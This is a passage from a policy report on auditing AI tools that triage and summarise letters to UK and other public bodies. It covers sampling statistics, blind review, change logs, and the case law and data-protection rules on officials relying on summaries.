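Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, argues that requiring human review can make matters worse. Green surveyed 41 documents that require or advise human oversight of government algorithms: 23 laws or bills, eight pieces of official guidance, and ten documents on two controversial kinds of risk assessment in American criminal justice and child welfare. Green found that most research contradicts the documents' assumption that people can reliably oversee such tools.

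Green concludes that requiring human review gives agencies a false sense of security. They can adopt a faulty tool because a person has the last word, and they and the supplier can blame that person when the tool fails. If a clerk with 400 letters to clear approves "transfer request" for the tenant with the damp bedroom, the record will show that the clerk made the decision.

Green's evidence mostly concerns predictions, so it may apply less to letters. A judge can't check a risk score against events that haven't happened yet, but a clerk who doubts a label can read the letter. Review should therefore work better for letters than for risk scores, provided that the clerk has the letter and the time to read it. The experiment with the emissions tables partly supports this, since people caught most of the errors that they could find by looking.

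Green would still allow human review, but an agency would have to justify in writing its decision to use an algorithm, with evidence that the planned review works, and could not start until the public had reviewed and approved the justification. *Rethinking the Loop* (2025), a report on AI in public benefits from the Center for Democracy & Technology and the Benefits Tech Advocacy Hub, likewise wants agencies to avoid tools that don't suit the situation. Green's full procedure is meant for high-stakes decisions and would be burdensome for software that forwards visa questions, but the demand for evidence is easier to meet. An office could take 100 old letters with agreed labels, replace the labels with wrong ones and slip the letters into the normal queue, with a safeguard so that nobody writes to the senders again. If staff corrected 80, the true correction rate would plausibly be between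 71 and 87 percent. The Foreign Office's record lacks this figure, and obtaining it would take a few hours of staff time.

### Where caseworkers want the help

The 13 front-line staff who took part in *Reimagining AI in Social Work* (2024) wanted software to take over administration or to improve services outside their own role. None favoured automating direct care. The most common suggestion, made by six of them, was a better way of finding support services. One described searching for a counsellor who worked with 11-year-old boys affected by domestic violence and took referrals from the right borough, information that might be on an obscure web page.

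Moon and colleagues cite field studies in which child welfare caseworkers distrusted their risk-scoring software, knew its weaknesses, and overrode its recommendations or manipulated the information they entered. In design sessions, homelessness caseworkers were interested in tools that would help them use their case notes. Gosciak and colleagues suggest that caseworkers should perhaps not use a chatbot at all for questions such as eligibility, where a mistake harms the client most, but that using one may be acceptable for less important questions.

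For letters, these views would roughly support automating the logging of names and reference numbers, and using software to suggest a category or find earlier correspondence. They would count against letting software decide alone that somebody gets no reply. Staff opinions are a good guide to what will be useful and what people will resist, but weaker evidence of what is safe, given that the Los Angeles caseworkers were such poor judges of their chatbot. Thirteen people is also a small group, and anyone may be reluctant to see their own work automated.

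### Reading the letters that nobody flagged

To find out what a system misses, somebody has to read letters it didn't flag. Suppose DWP's scanner flags 1,000 of the 25,000 letters that arrive in a day (the split is invented). An auditor reads a random 300 of the other 24,000 and finds none that needed a flag.

That sounds reassuring, but the sample is small. Call the share of unflagged letters that should have had a flag the miss rate. If it is 1 percent, each letter has a 99 percent chance of being fine, and the chance that all 300 are fine is:

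0.99^300 ≈ 0.05

A system with a miss rate of 1 percent would still produce a clean sample about one time in twenty. By the usual statistical standard, a clean audit therefore can't rule out a miss rate of up to about 1 percent, or 24,000 × 0.01 = 240 missed letters a day. The highest plausible rate after a clean sample is about three divided by the number of letters read.

| Letters read, all fine | Miss rate still possible | Missed letters a day | Reading time at two minutes each |
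|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 240 | 10 hours |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 72 | 33 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 24 | 100 hours |

How serious 240 missed letters would be depends on how many urgent letters there are. If 300 of the 1,000 flagged letters are really urgent and the scanner misses another 240, its recall is 300 ÷ 540, or 56 percent. A sample of 300 letters with no misses can't rule that out. If a sample of 3,000 had no misses, the worst plausible recall would be 300 ÷ 324, or 93 percent. An office can spread the reading over ten working days, as long as the system doesn't change during that time.

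If the auditor finds three urgent letters among the 300, the best estimate is again 240 urgent letters a day, but the true number could plausibly be from about 50 to 700. At least three people also get help sooner because the auditor found their letters.

An auditor who reads mainly the letters that scored just below the threshold should find more of the misses, but will learn little about the other letters. Suppose that 2,000 of the 24,000 fall in this band, and the auditor reads 200 of them and 100 of the other 22,000. Finding six urgent letters among the 200 would suggest about 60 in the band, and would help the office choose a better threshold. But finding none among the 100 would still be consistent with a miss rate of 3 percent, or 660 letters a day. The office needs the random sample to find messages among the lower-scoring letters like "Please don't ring me, he checks my phone".

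The number of letters an audit must sample hardly depends on how many an office receives. A council that gets 200 letters a day still has to read about 300 to rule out a miss rate above 1 percent, although that rate would mean only two missed letters a day. Audits are therefore more work for small councils relative to their size, but these councils could share the work if they use the same system with the same settings.

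### Hiding the machine's label

The auditor should not know what the system decided. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested the effect of seeing a model's suggestions. They had 410 people assign themes from a fixed list to quotations from community discussions in New York and Boston, some with suggestions and others without. The suggestions did not make people faster. On the New York quotations, people took 54 seconds per quotation without help and between 66 and 79 with GPT-4's suggestions, though an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were may explain the difference.

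People who saw the model's suggestions were more confident and adopted them often enough to change the overall distribution of labels. When Schroeder and colleagues used those labels as the correct answers, the model's measured performance rose significantly. An audit that shows reviewers the machine's label would therefore tend to overstate the machine's performance, and anchoring may have inflated the Consult tool's results in a similar way.

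Removing the label is not quite enough, because an auditor who knows that the whole pile is unflagged will expect nothing urgent. The office should mix in some flagged letters, including, say, 50 that specialists have agreed are urgent. These also test the auditors. If they recognise only 40 of the 50, they catch 80 percent of urgent letters, and a clean sample of 300 allows a higher miss rate:

3 ÷ (300 × 0.80) = 1.25 percent, or 300 letters a day

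A second AI model could read far more letters than a person, but it shouldn't see the first system's label either. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) found that a false claim from an earlier screening can change an AI judge's verdict even when the judge can inspect the evidence. Suppressing the influence of such claims also removed some helpful corrections, so telling the model to ignore them all may do the same. For an audit, withholding the label is simpler. Disagreement between models can help to choose extra letters for people to read, but it can't replace the random sample.

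### Quoting the request and asking the writer

Audits find errors after the event, but other measures could prevent some from doing harm, such as quoting the writer's request word for word in every summary. This adds little work, because ordinary software can check that the quoted sentence appears in the letter.

The model can still quote the wrong sentence. "The damp in the back bedroom has come back" is in the letter but isn't a request, and people are somewhat worse at spotting a real detail from the wrong place than a typing error. Gosciak and colleagues recommend exploring a similar approach for chatbots, in which the chatbot quotes the rules word for word, and are testing whether it makes caseworkers more accurate. They mention earlier work in which citations increased people's trust. If quotations made staff more trusting but no more accurate, they would make things worse, so an office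 should compare how many planted errors its staff catch with and without the quotation.

Only the writer knows for certain what they meant. An automatic reply could tell the tenant, "We understand that you want us to repair the bedroom wall by 15 January and that you do not want to move. If this is wrong, please tell us." Officials already ask for clarification when an information request is unclear.

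An automatic message asking writers to correct a misreading works only if they reply. In the Robodebt trials, 40 percent responded, though a message about a wall is less frightening than one about a debt. As an illustration, if an office misreads 50 letters in 1,000 and 40 percent of those writers correct it, 20 letters are put right and 30 are not. The office must not treat the lack of a reply as confirmation or as a reason to close a case. People who wrote by post, or who struggle with English, would probably reply least. An automatic message could also endanger someone whose partner reads their phone, so letters that mention abuse should go to a person first.

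Sending the message costs almost nothing, but staff have to read the replies, some of which will raise new problems. For a month, a council could send it in response to a random half of its letters and compare how many people in each half write again about the same matter. The time saved on repeat letters might make up for the time spent on replies.

### Watching "other" and recording changes

A label set needs an "other" category, and somebody has to read what goes into it. If an office received 25,000 letters a day and 5 percent were labelled "other", reading those at a minute each would take 21 hours a day, so a large office might read 100 and count the rest. A sudden rise in the count could reveal a new problem, such as a faulty batch of boilers, before anyone has made a category for it. The count alone can mislead, because models may underuse the label, as Consult did in the Scottish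 consultation. Auditors should therefore be free to choose "other" for any letter in the random sample, so that the office can compare how often they and the model use it.

The last measure is a log of every change to the prompt, the threshold, the list of categories or the underlying model. Each entry needs the date, the old and new versions, the reason and the name of the person who approved it, which takes a few minutes to write. Small changes can have large effects. For example, an instruction to avoid inaccuracies nearly doubled the number of overgeneralised summaries from one model. Before each change, the office should also run the old and new versions on the same few hundred letters with agreed labels and record which letters they sort differently.

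Without a log of changes to the triage system, an office can't safely combine its audit results. If auditors read 3,000 letters over ten days and somebody altered the system on the sixth, the results describe two different systems. The log also helps the office decide which letters to reread first. If auditors find missed emergencies in March and the log shows that somebody raised the urgency threshold on 12 February, the office can start with the letters sorted after that date.

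## What the law asks of officials who rely on a machine's reading

An audit can measure how often an office's system misreads letters. Whether a misreading makes the resulting decision unlawful depends on who had a duty to consider the letter and what that person had in front of them. Judges developed most of the rules before language models existed, in disputes about people who relied on someone else's reading.

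For most letters, the duty to consider what the writer says falls on an ordinary official. English courts have accepted since *Carltona v Commissioners of Works* (1943) that civil servants may take most decisions in their minister's name, and councils can delegate decisions to their officers. So the housing officer who decides what to do about the damp bedroom has to consider the tenant's letter, not the elected councillors. The cases are harder when a minister decides personally and relies on a summary.

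### When the person who decides must also read

The American rule comes from the Supreme Court's *Morgan v. United States* (1936). The Secretary of Agriculture had capped what agents could charge for buying and selling livestock at stockyards, and a statute entitled the agents to a full hearing first. They alleged that the Secretary had not heard or considered the evidence and arguments himself. The Court held that his order would be invalid if an assistant had done so in his place. "The one who decides must hear," wrote Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes. He allowed an examiner to take the evidence and competent subordinates to sift and analyse it, as long as the Secretary considered it before deciding.

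This rule proved difficult to enforce. Before the U.S. Supreme Court decided *Morgan v. United States* (1938), the Secretary had testified that he dipped into the bulky record to get its drift. The Court struck down his order, but mainly because the agents had never had a proper chance to answer the government's case. The justices added that courts should not probe how the Secretary had reached his conclusions, and in 1941 they disapproved of questioning him at all. An American who suspects that nobody read the file will therefore struggle to prove it. *Morgan* also concerns formal hearings, which letter writers don't get. When a federal agency proposes a rule, however, it must consider and respond to significant public comments.

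In *Minister for Aboriginal Affairs and another v Peko-Wallsend Limited and others* (1986), a mining company had told the government that much of a uranium deposit lay within land that the minister might grant to Aboriginal claimants. The department left this out of its briefing for the minister who made the decision. The High Court of Australia accepted that ministers can't read everything and may rely on their officials' summaries, which may omit insignificant facts. But if a minister relies entirely on a summary that omits a material fact he is bound to consider, he has failed to consider that fact and his decision is unlawful.

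The Federal Court of Australia's *Tickner v Chapman* (1995) dealt with letters from the public. Robert Tickner, the Aboriginal affairs minister, had imposed a 25-year ban on building a bridge to Hindmarsh Island in South Australia. The statute required him to consider a report by Professor Cheryl Saunders and the roughly 400 representations attached to it. The representations became available to his office only the day before he decided. He was in or near Sydney, and all but a few that staff faxed to him stayed in Canberra. An adviser read them and assured him that the report reflected them adequately.

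Chief Justice Black held that considering a representation requires "an active intellectual process directed at that representation". The minister could not rely instead on an adviser's opinion that another document reflected it, and urgency did not excuse doing so. The court upheld the order quashing the ban. Black also said that staff could properly sort representations into categories, group those in common form and, in some cases, summarise technical material such as financial documents. He thought that some representations might be summarised effectively, but that the minister had to see others for himself, such as those that made their point with photographs.

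The minister won *Minister for Immigration, Citizenship and Multicultural Affairs v McQueen* (2024) in the High Court of Australia. Joseph McQueen, an American citizen, had asked the minister to restore his cancelled visa. His case filled 213 pages, including a handwritten request, letters from his partner and children, and a parole board's finding that he would not present an unacceptable risk. The minister read only the department's 13-page summary and 15 pages of draft reasons, which he signed. The draft stated that the minister had considered McQueen's representations and documents, but the judges did not accept this.

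Two lower courts ruled that a minister who chose to decide personally had to read the representations personally. They thought McQueen's plea might make quite a different impression in his own handwriting. The High Court agreed that it might, but found no legal error in relying on the summary. According to AUSPUBLAW's *Departmental advice in ministerial decision making*, the principle is that ministers may rely on departmental summaries that are accurate and include all the material facts.

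The statutes explain much of the difference between the two results. Tickner's statute expressly required him to consider the representations and barred him from delegating the task, while the immigration minister's did neither.

English law is less willing to treat ministers as knowing what their officials know. In *National Association of Health Stores v Department of Health* (2005), retailers challenged a ban on the herbal product kava-kava because the minister had not known about certain research. The Court of Appeal held that this did not invalidate the ban, but Lord Justice Sedley rejected the argument that a minister knows in law whatever the department knows. In an earlier planning case that the court considered, a lawyer had argued that the Secretary of State knew the contents of a letter still in the department's postroom. A letter that software has labelled but no official has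 opened is in much the same position.

A landlord could not safely rely on this reasoning to claim it was unaware of a hazard. The deadlines under Awaab's Law run from the time a landlord becomes aware of a possible hazard. A council that had received the tenant's letter, scanned it and filed it under the wrong heading would probably fail to persuade a court or an ombudsman that it didn't know about the damp.

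### If a model wrote the summary

None of these judgments concerned a machine's summary, so how they apply to one is open to argument. The argument for allowing it is that the courts looked at what the summary contained, and an accurate 13-page summary of McQueen's papers would inform the minister equally well whether a person or a machine wrote it. Human summaries also leave things out, as the omitted uranium deposit shows.

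Ministers may rely on summaries because, as the High Court of Australia explained in *McQueen*, the law treats a department's collective knowledge and experience as the minister's own. The argument against machine summaries is that if a model writes the summary and no official reads the 213 pages, nobody in the department knows what they contain. English law seems even less favourable, because it doesn't treat even an official's knowledge as the minister's own, so a minister could hardly rely on a model having processed the pages. Under either approach, the safest course is for an official to read the original, correct the summary and take responsibility for it. The courts have already approved essentially this arrangement, but it takes up much of the time the software was meant to save.

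Leaving out a material fact carries the greatest legal risk, and it is also the mistake that automatic checks are worst at finding. A change of tone may not matter in law, since the loss of McQueen's handwriting did not. Even the more sensitive of the checks that Fox and colleagues devised for medical notes caught little more than a third of the notes that lacked a fact. A minister who relied on a similar check would decide most of the affected cases on incomplete information.

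In *McQueen* the High Court of Australia treated the duty as one to consider the representations as a whole, so omitting a sentence doesn't automatically invalidate a decision. Omitting the parole board's finding would be a greater legal risk than omitting a certificate for completing a course.

An office should also keep exactly what the decision-maker saw. The parties in the *Health Stores* case had agreed on a description of the minister's briefing, but the court remarked that it would have required the briefing itself, because judges often read a document differently from how an honest witness reads it. With AI, the equivalent evidence would include the summary as the decision-maker saw it, the instructions to the model and the model's version.

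Blaming the software is unlikely to help officials. Legal Futures' *CPS admits putting hallucinated cases before High Court* reports that the Crown Prosecution Service, which prosecutes criminal cases in England and Wales, cited cases invented by AI. The service told the judge that the "operative cause was human error", since staff had failed to check the references. The lawyers' duty to check was owed to the court rather than to a letter writer, but a department that signed off a faulty AI summary of a letter would be in a similar position.

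### Conscientious consideration

The Gunning principles set further rules for consultations in English law. They are named after a 1985 case about school reorganisation in the London borough of Brent, and the UK Supreme Court endorsed them in 2014. A public body must consult while its proposals are still at a formative stage, give enough reasons for people to respond intelligently, and allow them adequate time. It must also conscientiously take their responses into account when it decides, and this duty matters most when software reads the responses.

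A recent example, the High Court's *West Dulwich Action Group v London Borough of Lambeth* (2025), involved no AI. It concerned experimental traffic restrictions in south London. The council's consultation had many defects. To respond, households needed a reference number that appeared only on the envelope, which some people threw away. Most questions asked how the scheme should work and left little room to oppose it in principle. At a drop-in event, the officers met such hostility that they all took their lunch break at once, and people who arrived then had nobody to talk to.

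These defects did not make the consultation unlawful. According to Local Government Lawyer, the test was whether something had gone "clearly and radically wrong" with the process as a whole, and the judge held that it had not. The council lost because the judge found that it had wrongly failed to consider a 53-page presentation from the action group, according to BBC News' *Low-traffic neighbourhood unlawful*. The group gave the presentation, which contained 23 questions, to council officers at an online meeting in June 2024. The officers promised to pass it on, answer the questions and hold another meeting. The council made the traffic orders in August, three weeks before that meeting took place. The law firm Sharpe Pritchard's *Lessons in public consultation* identifies the duty to consider responses conscientiously as the decisive point.

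The council knew that people disliked the scheme, because it had calculated that 67.5 percent of respondents were unhappy or very unhappy with it. But the decision-maker could not learn from that figure what the 53 pages argued. A consultation tool can leave the same gap if it treats a long, original submission as one response among thousands and reduces it to a few themes. The Independent Water Commission's practice of having experts read the long submissions therefore makes legal as well as practical sense.

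Ordinary responses are harder to judge. The help that Black allowed in *Tickner*, sorting representations into categories and grouping those in common form, is close to what the government's Consult tool does. No English court expects a minister to read 50,000 forms. An official who has approved the themes, read a good sample under each and studied the unusual answers could argue strongly that they had considered the responses conscientiously. This is again an argument rather than a ruling, and it would be weaker for answers that fit no theme if nobody read them.

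Some councils are testing this arrangement on their local plans, which set out where building may take place. MHCLG Digital's *Stress testing an AI tool to explore its potential* (2026) describes planning officers in five authorities reviewing summaries from a tool called PlanAI to check whether they captured the consultation responses. MHCLG Digital's *Using AI to support faster local plan consultation analysis* (2026) reports that the tool was useful in the pilots for large volumes of responses, and quotes one participant as saying it was "not a replacement for officer expertise". A council that wanted to rely on that expertise in court would have to show what its officers had read.

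### Is sorting a letter a decision?

Letter writers can usually challenge a decision more easily than an administrative step that leads up to one. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), the Federal Court of Australia had to decide whether a computer-generated letter counted as a decision. A tax official had entered details into a template system, which produced a letter that appeared to offer a taxpayer a settlement including interest. The taxpayer paid the sum, but the tax office later pursued more interest and said it had never decided to waive it.

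Two of the three judges agreed with the tax office. They held that a decision needs both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of it, and that the official had never made up his mind about the interest. Justice Kerr dissented, arguing that the legal idea of a decision has to change as technology changes how governments decide. On the majority's reasoning, a "no response" mark that no official had thought about might not be a decision at all. An automatic reply that let the man with the hospital parking fine pay in two halves might also bind the council less than he assumed.

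Five years later, *Davis v Minister for Immigration, Citizenship, Migrant Services and Multicultural Affairs*, a High Court of Australia case about officials sorting requests by hand, pointed the other way. Only the immigration minister, acting personally, could replace a tribunal's decision with a more favourable one in the public interest. Under ministerial instructions, officials were not to pass on a request unless they were satisfied that the case had "unique or exceptional circumstances" (High Court of Australia, 2023). Officials closed two people's requests on this basis.

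The majority held that the officials had exceeded their powers. By judging which cases were exceptional enough, they had in effect judged the public interest, which Parliament had left to the minister. The Australian Government Solicitor's *Guidelines for referring cases to the Minister under the Migration Act* therefore describes the instructions as invalid.

*Davis* seems the better guide to triage, because the ruling rested on the screening's effect on the request, not on the department's name for it. A prompt that applied the same test to the same requests would presumably be unlawful too, since the minister would see just as few of them. But the ruling is narrow because it depends on a power that a minister must use personally, and most people who write about potholes or pensions are not asking a minister to use one. Officials may lawfully screen their letters, but the screening must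 be fair and rational.

### Scores that other people rely on

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them to a similarly significant degree. There are exceptions for contracts, explicit consent, and laws that contain suitable safeguards.

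In December 2023 the EU Court of Justice applied this rule to SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, which argued that it had only supplied a number and that the lender had made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender drew strongly on it. Otherwise neither company would owe the applicant a useful explanation, because the lender didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score and SCHUFA would not have decided anything.

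A sorting tool's label could count as a decision in the same way if officials draw strongly on it. To show that its staff exercise independent judgement, an office needs to know how accurate the tool is as well as how often staff accept its labels. Suppose the tool marks 1,000 emails "no response" and is wrong about 250. Staff who read every email carefully would leave about 750 marks in place. If they leave 950, they have corrected at most 50 of the 250 mistakes, and it would be fair to say that the tool is deciding. But if the tool were wrong about only 50, staff could leave 950 marks in place after reading carefully.

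The effect must also be significant. Failing to answer a letter giving an opinion on foreign policy would hardly qualify, but a delay in reading a letter about a family without food might. DWP has a good reply, because its letter scanner added a check to a process in which all letters already waited. People whose letters the scanner misses wait about as long as they would have without it, unless staff spend so much time on flagged letters that the others wait longer. The Foreign Office can't make the same argument, because its tool replaced sorting by people.

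The UK has since loosened its own version of Article 22 through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which gives organisations more freedom to make significant decisions by automated means alone. They must tell people about such decisions, let them comment, and give them a way to contest the outcome and have a person intervene. Stricter limits apply to decisions that use sensitive data such as health information, which would include the asthma of the boy in the damp bedroom. The Act treats a decision as solely automated if it has no meaningful human involvement.

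This gives departments a legal reason to say that a person reviews everything. These rights to be told and to object don't apply if the review is meaningful. They may apply if it is a formality, but the letter writer would need evidence of what happened inside the office to claim them. An office that tested its staff by planting wrong labels would have that evidence.

### The EU's list of high-risk systems

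The main duties in the EU's AI Act apply to systems that it classes as high-risk. Providers must manage risks, test for accuracy and keep logs. They must also design the system so that a person can oversee it, and the Act specifically mentions automation bias. High-risk uses include helping public authorities decide who is eligible for essential benefits and services, and classifying emergency calls.

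Most letter sorting probably falls outside the EU AI Act's high-risk category. The Act exempts a listed use if the system performs only a narrow procedural task or does preparatory work for an assessment, without materially influencing the outcome. Its introductory text gives the example of a system that classifies incoming documents into categories. This fits quite well with a tool that separates visa questions from petitions, but not with one that picks out benefit claimants in danger. A letter from someone with no food can matter as much as an emergency call, but the list refers to calls, not letters. The exemption does not apply if the system profiles people, for example by using their data to predict their reliability or behaviour.

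Under the Act as passed in 2024, the duties for uses on this list were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest. Britain is outside the EU and has no equivalent list, so a British department has to rely on data protection law, equality law and the general rules about fair decisions.

### "N/A" under appeals

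Much of what outsiders know about the British tools comes from the records describing each tool that departments publish under the government's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, which central departments have been required to follow since 2024. These records can appear late. The Foreign Office's tool went live in March 2024, and the department published its record 21 months later. The Independent reported in January 2025 that claimants were not told about DWP's letter scanner (Toth), and DWP published the scanner's record that November.

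Both departments entered "N/A" under appeals. DWP's reason was that the scanner doesn't affect anyone's benefit, and FCDO's was that staff review every email. Both reasons concern the formal outcome, but *Davis* suggests that the screening itself can amount to a decision.

The departments' accounts of risk have a similar gap. DWP states that its reviews identified no key risk at any stage. FCDO lists as its key risk that the software will copy a name or email address wrongly into the case system, and it promises that people will check the information before sending a response. That check doesn't cover cases where the department wrongly decides not to respond.

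In 2024 the Public Law Project, a legal charity, wrote to DWP on behalf of the Work Rights Centre, raising eight potential grounds for a legal claim over other DWP systems. The systems were software that selects requests for Universal Credit advances for extra checks and software that picks out payments to investigate or suspend. The charity argues that DWP's secrecy and its use of these tools may breach data protection, human rights and equality law. DWP had reported that its own analysis of the advances model raised no immediate concerns about discrimination, but it declined to publish the details because they might help fraudsters understand the model.

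That reason is weaker for the letter scanner. Telling claimants that software looks for signs of danger gives away very little, although publishing a list of trigger phrases would make it easier for somebody to exaggerate a crisis to get a faster answer. DWP's internal view that claimants "do not need to know" is also hard to reconcile with data protection law, which generally requires organisations to tell people how they use their information, whether or not a machine decides anything.

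Time limits make a challenge even harder. In England, a person who wants a court to examine whether an official action was lawful, a process called judicial review, normally has to apply promptly and within three months. The FCDO tool keeps its data for only 60 days, so its reasons for marking an email "no response" could be gone before that deadline. Someone who hears nothing for two months may not realise there is anything to challenge.

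An ombudsman can be more useful, because it can investigate poor administration, including delay and failure to reply, without a formal decision. The departments could help by replacing "N/A" with an address for people who think the system has overlooked their message, and by keeping the tool's data until the three months have passed.
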